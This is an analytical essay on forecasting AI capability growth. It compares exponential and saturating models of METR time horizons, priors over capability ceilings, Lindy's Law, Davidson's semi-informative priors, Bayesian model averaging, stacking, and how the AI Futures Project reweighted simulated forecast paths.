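If the break is a return to the old seven-month doubling time, AI will still reach year-long tasks by early March 2030. If capability stops rising at the break, AI will never reach them, and if progress speeds up, it will reach them before the end of July 2028. The last break was an acceleration. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use the 39%, or Alexander's 22%, as the weight on a saturating model. That probability first has to be divided among slowdowns, ceilings and accelerations, and the trend's age doesn't show how to divide it.

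### Who has the burden of proof?

Alexander concludes that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should explain their model of AI progress and where it departs from existing ones or, if they have no model, explain why they aren't using Lindy's Law. In the plateau forecasts he lists, including the S-curve for time horizons, the trends continued well past the point where the forecasters expected them to bend.

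deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, puts the burden on the other side. He considers it an extraordinary claim that we live at a time of civilisation-altering change, and wants extraordinary evidence for it. His argument is the weaker of the two as a guide to AI capability over the next few years, because it starts from the length of human history and ignores the measurements. Alexander's reply in 2024 was that priors of this kind are "easy-come, easy-go" and should give way to what people can observe. That applies equally to Lindy's Law.

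Alexander is largely right about short forecasts. Someone who is confident that AI will level off within a year, without offering a mechanism, is claiming much more than the trend's age supports, whether the trend is dated from 2019 or 2024.

His argument is much weaker against doubts that the trend will reach far higher levels. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 100,000 working years in July 2033. Lindy's Law gives the trend only a 54% chance of lasting until then if it began in 2019, and 28% if it began in 2024. A sceptic who thinks the present pace probably won't last that long can therefore cite the same law. Someone who is 90% sure that it will last needs a model to justify that confidence, just as much as a sceptic who is sure it won't.

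## How should prior weight be divided between the models?

The exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so dividing weight between the two models means choosing a prior over the ceiling, K. The share of that prior below the threshold, L, matters most for a forecast. A forecaster who gives saturation a 30% chance can still be 94% confident that AI will eventually do month-long tasks, if only 6% of the prior puts the ceiling below that level. The usual rules for expressing ignorance give different priors, so none of them settles the choice. Knowledge of what could hold AI below the threshold is a better guide.

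### Everything ends, but where?

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that all apparently exponential growth eventually runs into limits, and that AI will do so "quite soon". The general claim is almost certainly true, since physics alone makes the ceiling K finite. But a finite ceiling can still be above the threshold L, so whether AI can reach the threshold depends on how K compares with L.

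Suppose a forecaster puts a weight w on unbounded growth and spreads the rest log-uniformly over ceilings from a to b hours, so that every doubling of K is equally likely. The chance of ever reaching L is then

w + (1 − w) × ln(b/L)/ln(b/a).

For example, if w is 70% and the range runs from 16 to 1,000,000 hours, the range contains 15.9 doublings, and 12.5 of them, or 79%, lie above 167 hours. The chance of ever reaching month-long tasks is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.79, or 94%. The table gives this chance for different upper ends of the range.

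| Highest possible ceiling | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 89% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 94% | 87% |
| 7,000,000 hours | 95% | 89% |

The last row is roughly the horizon that today's chips would allow if they improved to the limit calculated earlier from Landauer's principle. A forecaster who insists that all growth ends can also move the whole 70% from infinity to ceilings above a million hours without changing either number in the middle row.

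The upper end of the range for the ceiling determines the latest date at which a ceiling could stop the current trend. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon reaches 10,000 hours in April 2029 and a million hours in April 2031. Choosing 10,000 hours therefore assumes that any ceiling would stop the trend within two and a half years. Choosing a million hours implies about a 13% chance that the ceiling lies within the next two years of exponential growth, compared with the 22% that Astral Codex Ten got from Lindy's Law for a break of any kind.

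The lower end matters less. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks, and the frontier horizon has since reached about 40 hours. Removing the ceilings below 40 hours would raise the 94% to 96%. But the horizon estimate is uncertain, and a measured 40 hours could be 17 if the human task times are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered. Kinniment and colleagues also warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A lower end of 16 hours is therefore cautious but still defensible.

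### A deadline brings in the pace

Most forecasts are about whether AI will reach a threshold by some date, and a curve can pass that threshold, L, only after the date. The table gives the date each curve reaches year-long tasks. Every curve starts at 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and initially grows at a rate of one doubling per 3.6 months.

| Ceiling | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 hours | late March 2029 | February 2032 |
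| 10,000 hours | end of August 2028 | end of October 2029 |
| 100,000 hours | start of August 2028 | late March 2029 |
| none | end of July 2028 | end of July 2028 |

If the saturating model is a logistic, the 70/30 prior gives an 86% chance of reaching year-long tasks by the end of 2028, almost as high as the 87% chance of ever reaching them. If it is a Gompertz curve, which slows from the outset, the chance by the end of 2028 is only 70%, because even with a ceiling of a million hours the curve doesn't reach year-long tasks until January 2029. The prior over the ceiling, K, is the same in both cases.

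Uncertainty about the pace can matter even more. If half the weight on each curve goes to the old seven-month doubling time, the logistic version's 86% falls to 43%, but the chance of ever reaching year-long tasks doesn't change.

### Equal weights depend on the list of models

Even if every model gets the same weight, the prior probability of saturation depends on which models are on the list. Epoch AI's comparison used eight curves without ceilings, so equal weights would give saturation a probability of zero. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data had one S-curve among four models, which would make it 25%. The five formulas in the first section include two that saturate, the logistic and the Gompertz curve, which would make it 40%.

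A forecaster can reduce this problem by first deciding how likely a ceiling is, then dividing that probability among the saturating curves and the rest among the unbounded ones. Adding a second S-curve then splits the weight on saturation without increasing it.

The unbounded part needs dividing too. A single formula covers most of the curves:

growth rate = r(h/h₀)^ε × (1 − h/K).

Without a ceiling, an ε of −1 gives linear growth, 0 gives exponential growth and 1 gives the hyperbola. Values in between make the proportional growth rate fall or rise more gently. The exponential is one point in this continuous family, where ε and 1/K both equal zero. A forecaster who puts 50% on "the exponential" can reasonably mean that ε is too close to zero, and K too large, to affect the forecast, without believing that ε or 1/K is exactly zero.

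### Spreading the ceiling evenly

The log-uniform prior suits a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling's order of magnitude. It makes a ceiling between 100 and 200 hours as likely as one between 10,000 and 20,000. A forecaster can also spread the probability evenly over K itself, or over 1/K, which is zero for an exponential. The table keeps the range at 16 to 1,000,000 hours and the weight on saturation at 30%.

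| Probability spread evenly over | Chance that K exceeds 167 hours | Chance of ever reaching month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| ln K | 79% | 94% |
| 1/K | 10% | 73% |

A uniform prior over the ceiling K puts nearly all of its weight on enormous ceilings, while a uniform prior over 1/K puts most of its weight just above 16 hours. A uniform prior over log K is the most sensible of the three for AI, because the ECI behaves like a logarithm of the horizon, so a log-uniform prior in hours is close to a uniform prior over the ECI.

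Human time doesn't match difficulty perfectly, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes, far below the example's lowest ceiling of 16 hours. The relation could still change at lengths for which METR has few tasks.

A log-uniform prior also needs a lower and an upper bound. Raising the upper bound without limit pushes the probability above any fixed threshold toward 1, and lowering the lower bound toward zero pushes it toward 0. The largest measured horizon can serve as the lower bound, and physical limits give a rough upper bound.

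### Is the exponential the default?

The physicist who disputed the infinite horizon on the AI Futures Project's post also argued more generally that the exponential is usually the right choice, partly because it is the "maximal-entropy trend". Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The maximum-entropy distribution is the most spread-out one that fits what the forecaster already knows, so the result depends on that knowledge, which he didn't specify.

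His claim holds if a forecaster knows only the mean and variance of the monthly change in the logarithm of the horizon, and both are the same every month. Under the maximum-entropy distribution, the changes are then independent and normally distributed, and the expected logarithm rises in a straight line. But assuming a constant mean already assumes an exponential trend. If the mean change shrank by 10% every month, the same method would produce a curve that levels off.

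If the forecaster knows only the range of possible ceilings, maximum entropy gives an even spread over that range, so the forecaster must again choose between K, ln K and 1/K. The group's reply to the physicist was more useful than a general default. The group agreed that exponentials are much more common than superexponentials, but defended an exception for time horizons with a specific argument about how AI and human performance improve with time.

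### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster can also base a prior on similar cases. Davidson did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year how much labour and compute went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

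Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month. As with equal weights, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

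Davidson therefore set the chance of success in the first trial, 1/N, by judgment. He also had to choose how quickly failures should lower it. With his preferred choice, the chance falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures, and the probability of m more failures in a row is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

This is the Lindy formula with N − 1 trials added to the age. If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

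He chose N by looking at four groups of similar cases:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or even 1/300 | weakly |
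| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. For the most relevant group, he listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tried to allow for the failures the list left out. He considered all four arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the reference classes and the adjustments for other kinds of trial as the most important part of the framework.

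The other two kinds of trial are a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers and a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system. Both inputs were growing fast, so there would be many more trials before 2036. That raised the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% for research work and to 15% for compute. Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% across the assumptions he found plausible.

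The initial weights are then updated according to how probable each version made the observed record. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to three versions, with first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The probability of the 64 years without AGI is 12% under the first version, 61% under the second and 94% under the third. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4%, because the 1/10 version has lost most of its weight.

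### What carries over to growth curves

To apply the method to a ceiling, we can treat each doubling of the time horizon as a trial and an end to growth as a "success". Going from GPT-2's two seconds to 40 hours takes about 16 doublings. Month-long tasks are about two doublings beyond 40 hours, and year-long tasks about six. The values of N are again made up.

| N | Chance of two more doublings | Chance of six more doublings |
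|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 89% | 74% |
| 10 | 93% | 81% |
| 30 | 96% | 88% |

These results are close to those from the log-uniform prior, though both sets rest on invented inputs. The method requires the forecaster to state how long growth of this kind usually lasts. To choose N from evidence, someone would have to record how many doublings other technologies went through before levelling off, including those that stalled early.

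Davidson's method of updating weights also applies to growth curves, but the evidence can shift the weights in the opposite direction. In his framework, each year without AGI makes it more likely that AGI is impossible. An initial weight of 20% on impossibility rises to 23% by 2020 if the first-year chance of AGI is 1/300, and to 67% under Laplace's rule. A growth curve with a ceiling below L corresponds to impossibility. Each record horizon rules out some of those ceilings, so the weight on them falls long before AI reaches the threshold.

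Davidson's framework can't use that evidence, because the person in isolation never learns how capable AI has become. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, since AI was still far from AGI. The progress since then is a reason to raise them. His framework also can't represent an end-point (a date or level by which the event will probably have happened), so by his own account it can't express a log-uniform prior.

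A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* made the more basic objection that there is no clear-cut first trial, so its probability is meaningless and the framework useless. That goes too far, because Davidson can choose the probability so that success within the first 20 years has, say, a 10% chance, and then it hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year. The starting point for time horizons is also arbitrary, since METR's data happen to begin with GPT-2. But with an N of 10, counting ten doublings before GPT-2 would raise the chance of two more doublings only from 93% to 95%.

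### What would hold AI below the threshold?

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects to any forecast that extends a trend without explaining why it should continue. It calls this "mysticism" and mocks it with a graph from *The Economist* that predicts when the first 14-bladed razor will arrive. It is criticising a forecast of AI revenue, but the objection also applies to a 70% weight on unbounded growth and to a ceiling read off a fitted S-curve.

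A forecaster can set the prior by starting with causes. In the example, the chance of a ceiling below 167 hours is 0.3 × 0.21, or about 6%. Only two of the mechanisms examined earlier could plausibly keep AI below that level for good: a lasting restriction, or a permanent failure to build machines that learn on the job as people do. The 6% is reasonable only if it matches the combined probability the forecaster would give those two causes.

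Someone who assigns a 10% probability to a lasting restriction alone needs a different prior. Such a restriction would hold capability near one level, so its probability shouldn't be spread over ceilings up to a million hours. If they put all of that 10% on ceilings below 167 hours and keep the original prior for the other 90%, the chance of month-long tasks falls from 94% to 84%.

Physical limits mostly help to set the upper end of the range of possible ceilings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, considers three feedback loops through which AI could build better AI, including one through better software. Estimates like these can rule out endless growth. But raising the highest possible ceiling from one million to seven million hours changed the estimated chance of month-long tasks by only one percentage point,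 so even a good estimate of the physical limits would barely change that forecast.

### Mean and median in a mixture

Once the weights are set, a forecaster has to summarise curves that end up very far apart. As an example, the table shows the horizons, in hours, of the three curves from the first section. The accelerating curve has a weight of 20%, the exponential has 50%, and the logistic with a ceiling of 200 hours has 30%.

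| Date | Accelerating (20%) | Exponential (50%) | Logistic (30%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2027 | 769 | 403 | 164 | 404 | 403 |
| 20 May 2028 | 14,800 | 1,280 | 190 | 3,650 | 1,280 |
| 20 October 2028 | 31 million | 3,350 | 197 | 6.2 million | 3,350 |

By October 2028 the mean is almost exactly a fifth of the accelerating curve's horizon, and the other 80% of the weight hardly affects it. A month later the accelerating curve reaches infinity, and so does the mean. Any positive weight on that curve, even 1%, would make the mean infinite.

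The median avoids this but does not reflect the risk of a plateau. It equals the exponential's horizon on all three dates, and would still do so if the logistic's weight were 1% or 49% and the exponential's weight changed to compensate.

Averaging the arrival dates doesn't work either. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as a series of improvements that arrive at random, at a rate proportional to capability raised to the power ε. If ε is positive, capability is certain to become infinite in finite time. The wait is roughly 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate, so it becomes extremely long as ε approaches zero. When values of ε just above zero are possible, the mean wait is infinite.

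For illustration, Li and colleagues used a prior under which ε has a 74% chance of being positive. If ε is positive, the explosion is certain to come, and the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The mean wait is nevertheless infinite, which would suggest that the explosion never comes. Mean capability in their model is also infinite at every future date, as is the mean of its logarithm, because there is always some chance, however small, of an explosion before that date. Taken alone, mean capability would suggest that the explosion has already happened.

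Probabilities of arrival by a given date avoid all these problems. The next table keeps the weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, but gives the logistic the log-uniform ceiling from 16 to 1,000,000 hours. Ceilings below 40 hours count as "never".

| By | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | 20% | 0% |
| End of 2027 | 93% | 0% |
| End of June 2028 | 94% | 20% |
| End of 2028 | 94% | 86% |
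| Ever | 94% | 87% |

The probabilities jump because each curve has a single growth rate. Spreading the weight over many growth rates would smooth the probabilities and lower those for the end of 2028. The last row would stay the same, since it depends only on the weight given to ceilings below each threshold.

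## How should new data change the weights?

New data should move weight towards the models under which the data were more probable. An exponential and a logistic with a distant ceiling make almost the same near-term predictions, so measurements that stay on trend rule out low ceilings but barely change the weight on high ones. Forecasters can also weight models by how well they predict held-out data, or discard simulated paths that miss an observation. Each method can turn a small or uncertain difference into near certainty.

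### Bayesian model averaging

The statistician Jennifer Hoeting and colleagues explained Bayesian model averaging in a well-known tutorial in 1999. A forecaster starts with a prior weight for each model and a prior over each model's unknown parameters, then works out how probable each model made the data. Different parameter values give different probabilities, so the forecaster averages them over the prior:

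p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

Here M is the model and θ its parameters. This average is the marginal likelihood. The forecaster multiplies each model's prior weight by its marginal likelihood, rescales the results to add up to 1, and averages the models' forecasts using these new weights. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is called the Bayes factor.

This example uses the earlier prior of 70% on an exponential and 30% on a logistic whose ceiling, K, is log-uniform between 16 and 1,000,000 hours. The horizon is 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and is doubling every 3.6 months. In late June 2027 METR measures 160 hours, exactly what the exponential predicts. The table assumes that 95% of measurements fall within a factor of two of the true horizon.

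| Ceiling | True horizon in late June 2027 | Likelihood of measuring 160 hours, relative to the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 50 hours | 0.4% |
| 100 hours | 87 hours | 23% |
| 200 hours | 117 hours | 68% |
| 1,000 hours | 150 hours | 98% |
| 10,000 hours | 159 hours | almost 100% |
| none | 160 hours | 100% |

The likelihood is nearly flat for ceilings K above 1,000 hours. Averaging it over the prior on K gives a Bayes factor of 0.79 for the logistic against the exponential. Because 79% of that prior lies above about 165 hours, the measurement has roughly the same effect as ruling out every ceiling below 165 hours and leaving the rest unchanged.

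The weight on saturation falls only from 30% to 25%, and the chance of ever reaching year-long tasks rises from 87% to 93%. If the measurement were as imprecise as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the weight on saturation would fall to 27%. Each further doubling on trend would rule out about another sixteenth of the original prior over ceilings.

### The prior over the ceiling can decide the result

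The same 160-hour measurement gives very different weights under other priors over K.

| Prior over the ceiling | Bayes factor | Weight on saturation afterwards | Chance of ever reaching year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over K, 16 to 1,000,000 hours | 1.00 | 30% | 99.9% |
| Even over ln K, same range | 0.79 | 25% | 93% |
| Even over 1/K, same range | 0.12 | 5% | 96% |
| Even over ln K, 16 to 200 hours | 0.15 | 6% | 94% |
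| Even over ln K, 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours | 1.00 | 30% | 100% |

A model's marginal likelihood depends on how wide its priors are, which leads to the Lindley–Bartlett problem, described by Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett in 1957. Suppose a model has one more parameter than a simpler model, with a prior spread evenly over a range of width W, and only values in a much narrower range of width d fit the data. Its marginal likelihood is then roughly the likelihood at the best fit times d/W. Doubling W halves the marginal likelihood, even though the best fit and the forecast barely change. With a wide enough prior, the simpler model has the higher marginal likelihood almost regardless of the data.

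The logistic's extra parameter is 1/K, where K is the ceiling, and the exponential is the case where 1/K is zero. Lowering the smallest possible ceiling from 16 hours to one hour makes the range of 1/K sixteen times as wide and cuts the Bayes factor from 0.12 to 0.007. The lower factor would count heavily against saturation, even though AI passed a one-hour horizon in early 2025 and nobody now believes in the added ceilings. Before comparing the models, forecasters can avoid this problem by removing ceilings that older data already rule out.

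Extending a log-uniform prior on the ceiling to higher values has the opposite effect. The added ceilings are so high that the logistic behaves like an exponential, so the Bayes factor moves towards 1.

The weight on saturation varies sixfold across the table, but the chance of ever reaching year-long tasks stays between 93% and 100%, so the chance is more useful to report.

### When every candidate is wrong

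Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues call the method flawed when none of the candidates is true (*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, 2017). As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to the candidate closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict much better.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Half of all new AI systems bring a big jump in capability and half a small one. Model A always gives a big jump a 90% chance, and model B always gives it 20%. After ten big jumps and ten small ones, the odds in favour of B are

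(0.2 × 0.8)¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 315 to 1.

If A and B started with equal weights, the averaged forecast now puts the chance of a big jump at 20%. A mixture with 43% on A and 57% on B would give the correct 50%.

Stacking finds that mixture. The forecaster leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability it gives to the missing observation. The stacking weights w are the ones that maximise

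Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | the other data, Mₖ) ),

where yᵢ is the observation left out and Mₖ is the k-th model. Yao and colleagues use an approximation that avoids refitting every model for every observation. They recommend stacking in general, and a cheaper method, described below, when computing time is short.

A stacking weight isn't the probability that a model is true, since A gets 43% in the example although it is certainly false. Stacking also can't add a model that was left out of the set. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats a warning from Yao and colleagues that a weighted mixture can't reproduce every kind of truth. For instance, a mixture of a steady exponential and a permanent plateau includes no path where progress stalls for a year and then resumes.

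Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, applied stacking to METR's data. He compared a straight line for ability with a line that bends once. The best-fitting bend came in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep as before. The bent line got 64% of the stacking weight. He called this result "a lean, not a clear win" and found that the two lines fitted almost equally well.

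### What a six-point gap is worth

In the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, the four curves' total log probabilities for left-out results differed by at most about six points. A forecaster who treats these scores like log marginal likelihoods would give the best curve odds of about 400 to 1 over the worst, since e⁶ is about 403.

That calculation ignores the standard error of the gap. Another sample of tasks might have produced a gap of two points, or reversed the order. The less computationally demanding method that Yao and colleagues recommend allows for this by repeatedly giving the observations random weights, calculating the model weights each time, and averaging those model weights. The table shows roughly what model weights this method gives for a six-point gap with different standard errors.

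| Standard error of the gap | Weight on the better-scoring curve | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 403 to 1 |
| 5 points | 87% | 7 to 1 |
| 10 points | 72% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 20 points | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |

The difference has a large effect on the forecast because the reanalysis's S-curve almost never reaches month-long tasks. If the S-curve and the straight line were the two curves six points apart, the first row would put the chance of reaching month-long tasks below 1% with the S-curve ahead and above 99% with the straight line ahead. With a standard error of ten points, those chances would be about 28% and 72%.

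The relevant standard error is that of the difference between two totals. It can be much smaller than the error of either total, because odd results that lower both totals cancel out in the difference. But a standard error calculated from individual task results may be too small, because all the results from one AI system reflect how far that system is above or below the curve.

A deeper weakness is that these scores barely test the growth curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* lets each system's ability differ from the curve, since systems released on the same day needn't be equally capable. When one task result is left out, the system's other results still show how able it is, so the prediction hardly depends on the curve. Leaving out all the results from the newest systems would be a harder test, but few systems are available for it.

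The gaps between models can be large enough to settle narrower questions. Korenblit also compared three distributions for how much people's times on the same task vary. A heavy-tailed distribution beat the log-normal by 67 points and the Weibull, which the reanalysis had suggested trying, by 122. METR has many repeated timings for this comparison, but only one history of AI progress for comparing growth models.

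### Short tests and long forecasts

Epoch AI did test curves on later systems, measuring errors at the next data point and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Even a year is short compared with the forecasts people want. Suppose the horizon follows a logistic with a ceiling of 2,000 hours, so that it never quite reaches year-long tasks. An exponential with the same starting point and current growth rate is then too high by

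- 2% after six months
- 14% after one year
- a factor of 3 after two years
- a factor of 21 after three years.

Measurement error would hide the first two differences, so both curves would get good scores in a one-year test.

The tests also overlap. Epoch AI's first cutoff for METR's horizons was January 2024, and it published the comparison in April 2026, which leaves room for only four separate six-month periods. Most of them fall within the same burst of progress from reasoning models. Doing well in all four shows that a curve can follow that burst, but it is weak evidence about what happens at horizons fifty times longer.

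### Why equal weights are hard to beat

With so little data, a forecaster may do better by weighting the models equally than by estimating weights. A simple average of several forecasts often beats a combination whose weights were estimated from past accuracy, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that combining models can improve forecasts substantially, but that researchers still understand little about which methods of combining them work best.

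Errors in the estimated weights explain much of the puzzle. Let two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with typical sizes of 1 and 1.2. With weight w on the better forecast, the expected squared error of the combination is

w² + 1.44(1 − w)².

The best weight is 59%, which gives an error of 0.590. Equal weights give 0.610, only 3% worse. Estimated weights beat equal ones only if they usually fall within nine percentage points of 59%. Estimating them that closely takes about 29 independent past errors from each forecast, far more than the four separate periods in Epoch AI's test can provide.

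Equal weights do worse when one forecast is clearly bad. If its typical error is twice the other's, the best weight on the better forecast is 80%, and equal weights raise the expected squared error by 56% compared with that weighting. In that case, a couple of past errors can be enough to justify unequal weights. So it makes sense to drop curves that the data clearly reject and weight the rest about equally, at least for forecasts of the next year.

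The puzzle doesn't justify equal weights on "reaches year-long tasks in 2028" and "never reaches them", because it concerns forecasts that people have checked many times, and nobody has such a record for forecasts about whether AI will level off. That part of the weighting still has to come from the prior over the ceiling.

### Weighting simulated paths

Large forecasting models have too many parameters to average over by hand, so forecasters simulate paths from the prior and weight each one by the probability of the observation given that path. A simpler version keeps only the paths that come close to the observation.

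The AI Futures Project did this in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues had estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They kept their model's prior distributions unchanged and selected the simulated paths that matched this estimate. In those paths, the median date for the milestone they focused on, the superhuman AI researcher, was February 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

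The observation was a surprise. The project had published its previous forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive, by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Fewer than 40 in 1,000 of his simulated paths would have reached that speed-up. A larger simulation would produce more such paths, but they would still come from the edge of the prior, where forecasters have usually thought least about whether the parameter values make sense together.

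The team then added a second observation, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. This made the predicted dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November was slower than the growth over those months in most paths that reached 1.7 in November.

Suppose a typical path selected on November alone had a speed-up of 1.1 in May, and the excess over 1 grows exponentially. On that path, the excess rose from 0.1 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 2.1 months. On a path that also matches the May observation, it rose from 0.2 and doubled every 3.3 months. The next three doublings would take until mid-May 2027 on the first path and until around the start of September on the second, so including the May observation makes the date three and a half months later.

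### Uncertainty in the 1.7

Keeping only the paths close to 1.7 treats the estimate as almost exact, but METR gave a wide range for the total speed-up and guessed AI's share.

The next table shows the effect of allowing for such error, using three made-up groups of paths. The typical error is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

| Speed-up in November | Share of paths before | Estimate of 1.7 is exact | Typical error of 15% | Typical error of 30% |
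|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80% | 0% | 26% | 67% |
| 1.4 | 16% | 0% | 45% | 25% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 100% | 29% | 8% |

If the estimate has a typical error of 30%, the fastest group's share only doubles, from 4% to 8%, whereas an exact estimate would raise it to 100%. The assumed error affects the result far more here than any detail of the simulation, so a forecast based on this kind of filter should show results for several error sizes.

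Discarding paths outright is also risky because early figures change. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75%. Someone who had kept only the paths near 65% would have had to bring back paths they had discarded.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that 1.7 is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not in the compute used for experiments. He cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold without extra help from AI. A lab whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli expects experimental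 compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's labour does. If the two effects multiply and together double the pace, each contributes a factor of about 1.4, which would have been much less surprising.

Tadepalli also cites a survey at OpenAI, in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. But the survey compares new AI with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger than the survey implies.

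His point about experimental compute is the stronger one. AI may still be part of the explanation, since a lab may buy the extra compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. But compute is expensive and can't keep growing at twice its trend for long, so a speed-up that depends on it should not go as far as one from AI labour alone.

Even a perfectly measured speed-up leaves some parts of a forecast unchanged. Some people expect AI to automate AI research and then level off in fields where results are hard to check. Tadepalli notes that METR's report contains no evidence against that view. A 1.7-fold speed-up in AI research is about equally likely whether or not such a ceiling exists, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

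### Reweight or replace?

Reweighting can only shift weight among paths that a model already contains. If the model is wrong, the paths that end up with the most weight may match the observation for the wrong reasons and then give a bad forecast.

A forecaster can put a number on this worry by reserving some prior weight for "my model is wrong". For example, give that possibility 10%, and suppose that an unknown better model would have given the observation a 30% chance. If the existing model gave it 4%, the probability that the model is wrong rises to

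(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 45%.

If the existing model had given the observation a 20% chance, the result would have been 14%. After two independent observations that the model gave a 4% chance each, it would be 86%. One such surprise is therefore a reason to examine the model closely, and a second is usually a reason to stop relying on it. The number of predictions checked also matters, because even a perfect model should produce about one 4% surprise in every 25 predictions.

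It helps to know which assumption the surprise contradicts. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). METR's report challenged that assumption, which is a better reason to rebuild that part of the model than the 4% alone. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong, considering different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

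The group had already changed its forecasts that year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates of the METR horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. This was an ordinary update, because new measurements bear directly on the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change rested on judgement, since measured horizons don't show what horizon is needed to automate coding. The group's addition of revenue and coding speed-ups in August, by contrast, changed the model itself.

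Sometimes it is better to replace the measurement than to change the weights. For instance, Nguyen and Fithian's re-estimated horizons predicted held-out results better than METR's. If a bend in the trend comes from the old scale, changing the weights on the growth curves would be a mistake.

Forecasters can also check whether they would have updated in the other direction. Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 30% chance, and expects with 25% probability to see a report that would raise this to 60%. If the report doesn't come out that way, the chance has to fall to 20%, because

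0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

Anyone who would have stayed at 30% after a dull report started with the wrong figure. Tadepalli finds people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric" in this way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that people were right to move towards earlier dates, but that many were correcting for evidence they should have taken into account months before. He also worries that some have moved their dates too far.

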